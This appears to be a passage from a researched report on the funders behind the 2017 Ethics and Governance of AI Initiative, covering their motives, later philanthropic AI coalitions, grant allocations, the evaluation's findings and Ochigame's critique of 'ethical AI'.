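Hoffman is willing to discuss existential risk. In a podcast conversation with the technology critic Aza Raskin, which the Center for Humane Technology published, he asked how to "navigate the friction between technological optimism and existential risk". He said that he and Raskin agreed on a lot about AI but differed on its development and direction.

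Hoffman's optimism is compatible with the fund's focus on present uses of AI, and neither his launch statement nor the car comparison depends on a fear of extinction. But the comparison leaves out the people the fund was most concerned about. A driver chooses to drive and benefits from it, while someone whose bank uses a hidden credit score is more like a pedestrian, who has to live with other people's cars. Hoffman spoke about people in that position in 2017, but the argument of *Superagency*, at least as eWeek presents it, is mostly about people who choose to use AI.

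### Omidyar's money and Tisné's work since 2023

Omidyar Network returned to AI funding in 2023 with an initial $30 million for the "inclusive and responsible development" of generative AI, three times its pledge to the fund. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Omidyar Responsible AI funding* (2023) describes the aim as bridging gaps between industry, civil society and policymakers.

Tisné, until then a vice-president of Luminate, became chief executive of the AI Collaborative in November of that year, according to his biography on geopolitique.eu. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) places the AI Collaborative within Omidyar Network. Tisné was also France's envoy for public-interest AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, where he founded Current AI, a grant-making partnership. Current AI had $400 million from the French government, the AI Collaborative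 and other partners, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

Current AI is more hands-on than the 2017 fund, which emphasized applied research and education. It supports the development of open-source tools, access to data sets in fields such as health care, and audits of AI systems. In Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), Tisné said the world had "seen the harms of unchecked tech development", much the same lesson King had drawn from the events of 2016. Tisné returned to this idea before the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, discussing the lessons of social media regulation on *Window of Opportunity*, a podcast from the Centre for Communication Governance at a law university in Delhi.

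Hoffman also endorsed Current AI. He was one of eleven industry figures who signed an open letter in its favour, and the partnership lists him as a "champion", a separate category from the core partners. The list mentions no gift from him.

Omidyar Network's largest joint commitment came in October 2025, when its *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) announced a five-year programme by ten foundations, co-chaired by Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation. MacArthur's president is John Palfrey, former chairman of the Knight Foundation. The ten foundations' combined $500 million is more than eighteen times the size of the Initiative's fund.

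Michele Jawando, Omidyar Network's president, gave the reason as "AI is not destiny, it is design". She said it mattered who builds AI, who benefits from it and whose values shape it. Her explanation combines Omidyar's interest in design with Ibargüen's in values, and still does not address a machine that nobody can switch off. Humanity AI includes security among its five priorities, but describes it in terms of sectors such as energy and high standards for developers.

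The attitude to companies has changed more. In 2017 the backers wanted entrepreneurs to stay free to make a profit. In 2025 Palfrey said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies", and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reported that the coalition wanted to reduce the developers' control over the technology. Omidyar Network, which used to speak of harnessing markets, now says it wants to bend the digital revolution "toward shared power, prosperity, and possibility".

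Omidyar's philanthropy still has ties to the industry, however. Current AI counts Google and Salesforce among its core partners. Humanity AI's founding members are all philanthropies, but one of its first grants was $500,000 to the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded.

That grant was part of a round of more than $18 million in May 2026. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists among the recipients two organisations that the 2017 fund had supported in its first round: AI Now, which received $500,000, and Data & Society. Data & Society will lead a $3 million programme that brings people together in libraries to discuss how communities can direct the use of AI. Its partner, the Digital Public Library of America, began at the Berkman Klein Center. Omidyar Network also pays nine journalists to report on AI and power, including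 on algorithms in housing, education and criminal justice.

The remaining $10 million of the round was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) announced in September. Humanity AI is inviting American non-profits to propose community-led projects, and is especially seeking applicants who have not seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI. The 2017 fund had begun without an open call. Humanity AI's executive director, Beth Goldberg, now invites "the communities living with AI's consequences to set the agenda", and is willing to support a better future "with AI or without it". The new approach comes from other leaders and a larger coalition, so it is weak evidence of Pierre Omidyar's reasons nine years earlier.

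### Pallotta and the missing million

Jim Pallotta pledged $1 million, but none of the sources found includes a public explanation from him. The joint release quotes Omidyar, Hoffman, Ibargüen, Ito and Zittrain, but not Pallotta. In July 2017 the fund still counted him among the backers of its initial $27 million. That month's release ends with descriptions of the other four backers and the two university centres, but not of him.

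Later documents leave out Pallotta. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative names Knight, Hewlett, Omidyar Network and Hoffman as its four funders on its application site. Etulain and colleagues list the same four, with Luminate in Omidyar Network's place. The amounts they list add up to $26 million, the same total that the evaluators say the Initiative had raised by 2017. This is $1 million less than the announced $27 million, and Pallotta had pledged $1 million. The sources found do not explain why he is missing or what happened to the money.

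## Whether the grants matched the stated reasons

The Initiative awarded $23,325,884 to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022. Etulain and colleagues break the sum down by how the Initiative chose the recipients:

- The anchor institutions received $14,482,436 (62%) in annual grants. The Berkman Klein Center's share was $8,314,773 and the Media Lab's was $6,167,663.
- Organisations in the networks of the Initiative's director and the anchor institutions received $8,093,448 in 29 "network grants".
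- The winners of the AI and the News Challenge, an open call in 2019, received $750,000 in seven grants.

Open competition therefore decided about 3% of the spending, which is roughly what Knight's plan for no open call had implied.

### The grants by subject

According to the MIT Media Lab, the anchor institutions received $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million for work on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, the three areas Ibargüen had named. The evaluators later described the projects in an annex but did not add up the money by subject. The table below does so for grants to other recipients. It leaves out the anchor institutions because the annex does not divide their totals by topic. The classification is this report's own and is based on each project's main subject.

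| Main subject | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| News and online information | The Markup, Harvard's Shorenstein Center, University of Regina, CivilServant, Mozilla, Meedan, MuckRock, Seattle Times, Chequeado, Tattle, Rochester Institute of Technology, City University of New York, COGSEC | $3,475,000 to $3,875,000 |
| Fairness, explanation and accountability in general | AI Now, University of California Berkeley, Oxford Internet Institute, Leverhulme Centre, Data Nutrition Project, Princeton, Access Now, Data & Society, FAT ML conference | $2,677,845 |
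| Courts and surveillance | ACLU of Massachusetts, Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Harvard's engineering school | $1,170,000 |
| AI in particular regions | ITS Rio, New America (on China), Digital Asia Hub | $630,021 |
| AI in war | Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict | $280,685 |
| Opinion surveys about AI | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $250,000 |
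| Other | Legal Robot, two smaller Harvard programmes, WeRobot conference | $300,000 |

The first row gives a range because the funding for COGSEC, a 2021 conference on how to investigate media manipulation, is unclear. The annex lists the University of Texas at Austin and the Initiative's former director, Tim Hwang, at "$400,000 each". If each received $400,000, the grants outside the anchor institutions total about $9.2 million, $340,000 more than the evaluators report elsewhere. If they shared a single $400,000, the total is only $60,000 below the evaluators' figure. A grant to the University of Utah might account for that difference, because the evaluators credit Utah with a product but list no grant for it. The lower end of the range is therefore more likely.

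Some classifications in the table are debatable. For example, Legal Robot builds tools that collect public contracts, and counting that as information for journalists would move $100,000 into the first row. News would stay in first place unless there were several changes of this size.

Roughly two-fifths of the money outside the anchor institutions went to news and online information. That fits Ibargüen's main interest, which was in what people know, although Hwang and the steering committee were more involved in most of these grants than he was. The spending on courts and surveillance fits Hoffman's concern about hidden decisions in criminal justice. In one Pennsylvania case the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and a grantee of his fund, argued that a defendant should be able to challenge the DNA-analysis software used against him. It helped win a court order for the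 software company to give its code to the defence. Hoffman had not proposed such inspection himself.

The grants matched the stated reasons less well for autonomous vehicles, because no grant outside the anchor institutions was specifically for them. The Media Lab worked on them through the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the Berkman Klein Center wrote short guides for regulators. No outside grant was mainly about lending either, although loans were one of the main examples in the launch text. The closest was for research at the Oxford Internet Institute on why software alone cannot guarantee fairness. The bank HSBC drew on this research to check its own systems for bias.

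### A broad range of voices

The backers had said that a wide range of people should shape AI, but most of their money went to academics. Universities and their centres made up 18 of the 39 grantees and received 80% of the funds. Advocacy groups received 5%, research organisations and think tanks 5%, media outlets 4% and technology companies 2%.

The choice of anchor institutions explains most of this. Academic institutions received a little under half of the money that went to other grantees. An academic fund was a reasonable way to reach the experts named in the launch text, many of whom work at universities, but a poor way to reach faith leaders, whom the backers had also named. No religious organisation appears among the grantees, although the Seattle Times published an article during its year of funded coverage on how local faith groups were coming to terms with AI.

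Geography is a harder test, because the anchor institutions had international ambitions. The first round looked promising, since MIT Media Lab placed four of the seven outside grantees in Hong Kong, Rio de Janeiro, Cambridge and Brussels. But over the whole Initiative, Etulain and colleagues count only six grantees outside the United States, or 15%, and conclude that it "could have done more". Their count is slightly too low because it leaves out the University of Regina in Canada. Even on a generous count that includes Regina, both Oxford centres, the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge and Access Now, grantees outside the United States received only about $1.9 million, or 8% of the money.

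These figures cover only the grant holders, some of whom involved other people in their work. ITS Rio and the Berkman Klein Center ran a symposium on AI and inclusion with more than 170 participants from over 40 countries. CivilServant, which studies online behaviour, asked the communities it worked with to help choose its research questions. The ACLU of Massachusetts organised a week of action for students. People affected by AI therefore did take part, but usually in projects that professionals had designed and controlled.

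### The grant to GovAI

The $250,000 for GovAI, about 1% of the total, is the only grant clearly connected to existential risk. According to GovAI, the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became independent in 2021. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. GovAI's *About us*, written while the centre was still part of the institute, describes its focus as the politics of AI systems whose effects "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". GovAI's report on 2018 lists a paper on policy for superintelligent AI, a subject far from anything in the launch text.

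Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, surveyed 2,000 American adults with money from the fund and from Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Of 13 problems in governing AI, respondents gave the most weight to surveillance, fake content, cyber attacks and data privacy, which are close to the fund's own concerns. But the survey also asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person. About 12% of respondents expected such machines to be "extremely bad" for humanity, possibly to the point of extinction, and 5% expected them to be "extremely good".

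The fund also helped pay for a survey of experts, along with Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked a similar question of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The median respondent gave a 2% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

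The grant shows that the people who ran the fund did not rule out long-term risk as a subject and were willing to fund work alongside donors who worried about it, but it does not show that this worry motivated any of the five backers. A survey can tell policymakers what the public fears, which fits the backers' wish to bring more people into the discussion, but it does nothing to make a powerful AI easier to control. The grant was also not part of the July 2017 round, so it is less direct evidence of what the backers wanted. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a reference page on an effective altruism website, puts Open Philanthropy's support for GovAI at nearly $3 million by July 2022, about twelve times what the fund gave.

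### What the evaluators found

In August 2021, when the money was nearly spent, the Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital to evaluate the initiative. Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents, mostly grantees' proposals and reports, and interviewed 30 of the 37 people they approached. The interviewees were 25 grantees, three people from the anchor institutions and two outsiders. The evaluators also sent a survey to 37 grantees and received eight replies.

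Grantees produced more than 250 publications and 21 tools. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, and ten linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Seven grantees, who together had received $1,367,188, reported no effect beyond their papers or prototypes.

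Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own success to a funder, and its quality varies. Mozilla credited its fellows with contributing to changes at several platforms, including Twitter's ban on political advertisements, but conceded that the changes were hard to attribute to them directly. The Oxford Internet Institute has a stronger claim, because Amazon built a test for bias into one of its products and publicly credited the institute's research. Other successes may have gone unreported because some grantees had signed confidentiality agreements with companies or did not want to spoil a working relationship.

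The Initiative had no explicit "theory of change", an account of how its spending was supposed to produce results. The evaluators reconstructed one from the Initiative's documents and measured the grants against it. Goals reconstructed after the grants have been spent are likely to fit what the grantees did. The evaluation is therefore useful for learning what happened, but it cannot establish whether the backers got what they wanted in 2017.

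The grants can be judged more strictly against the funders' own statements. Omidyar wanted ethics to be part of the design stage. But only four grantees could point to specific changes at technology companies, and most of these changes were to products that already had millions of users, such as Pinterest's removal of anti-vaccination links. Amazon's bias test comes closer to his aim because developers can run it before they release a system.

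Hewlett hoped for a "learning network" across disciplines. Most projects did combine disciplines, and the FAT ML conference on fairness in machine learning grew from a small workshop into a major annual event where computer scientists and social scientists met. But the evaluators found no official effort to bring the funded projects together, and no sustained collaboration even between the two anchor institutions. The grants therefore did not produce a network among the grantees, if that is what Hewlett meant.

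### Ochigame's case against "ethical AI"

Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Joi Ito's AI ethics group at the Media Lab and left in August 2019. Ito resigned the following month from MIT and several boards, including Knight's, over his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December, Ochigame attacked the whole field in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), published in The Intercept.

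Ochigame argued that technology companies accept voluntary principles and mild laws that require technical adjustments, but resist laws that ban a product or sharply restrict it. Talk of "ethical AI" helped them by shifting the debate from whether to use a technology to how to use it fairly. Facial recognition was the main example. Four American cities had banned its use by 2019, while Microsoft lobbied for laws that would allow it if it was tested for bias.

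Some of the evidence came from inside the Media Lab. In late 2018 the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded group that included the lab, drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of software to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software altogether. They objected that the draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve, and urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito privately agreed that its members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed. Ochigame also reported that in January 2019 Ito met with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the two discussed how AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort.

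The fund's director, Hwang, had led Google's public policy work on AI, and the FAT ML conference took money from Google, Facebook and Microsoft as well as from the fund. Both facts suggest closeness to industry, but neither shows that a company decided what the fund paid for.

The article disclosed that Omidyar funds The Intercept. If anything, this makes the criticism more credible, because the outlet published an attack on a field that its own funder had helped pay for. But Ochigame mainly criticized the companies and Ito. The article mentions Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board but does not accuse him or Omidyar of giving to prevent regulation. In the dispute over the Partnership, Ochigame had cited the millions from foundations and individual donors as a reason the lab could take a bold position. Ochigame's argument was explicitly about effects, "regardless of individual actors' intentions",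 so it is weak evidence of why the backers gave.

Several of the grants complicate Ochigame's account of the funding's effects. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, received $500,000 and used part of it to hire a lawyer for its campaign against government use of face surveillance. Etulain and colleagues link the campaign to eight local bans in the state. Ochigame said the industry opposed this kind of law, and one of the four cities in the article, Somerville, is in Massachusetts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation took part in a campaign for a New York City law that makes the police publish how they use surveillance technology. Access Now, another grantee, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020, as Ochigame had wanted the Media Lab to do, and said publicly that the Partnership had not changed its corporate members' attitudes.

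The anchor institutions also challenged pretrial risk scores. Their researchers co-drafted a letter urging the Massachusetts legislature to examine the scores more thoroughly, and the legislature changed its bill accordingly. Ito and Jonathan Zittrain co-authored a paper arguing that the debate should shift from predicting what defendants will do to finding out what would help them. Some of the strongest criticism of technical fixes therefore came from work the fund supported.

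This evidence does not entirely refute Ochigame, whose claim was about most well-funded work on AI ethics. The grant to the ACLU of Massachusetts was about 2% of the fund's spending. The evaluators report that the Initiative's leaders meant it as a counterweight to industry, and Zittrain told the evaluators that large companies supported more doctoral researchers than universities could. Those interviews took place after Ochigame's article, when the leaders had reason to stress their independence. However, Knight had already contrasted the universities with an industry-driven effort in 2017. The leaders were also on good terms with the companies. In 2018, before Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress, people from both anchor institutions went to a dinner with him to offer advice on content moderation.

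In response to the article, the education writer Stephen Downes doubted that such dealings were unique to ethics and was sure that "a lot of that happens all the time". *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), an academic collection, reprinted the article next to an essay by Corinne Cath and Os Keyes on capital and complicity in AI ethics.

Luke Munn, a media scholar, reached a related conclusion without discussing the fund's donors. *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (Hendrix 2022) reports that Munn pointed to more than 80 sets of ethical principles for AI and complained that most were vague and often had no means of enforcement. That objection applies to some of the work the fund paid for. The Berkman Klein Center used part of its money to compare such principles, and it advised the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on a set that 42 governments adopted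 but that is not legally binding.
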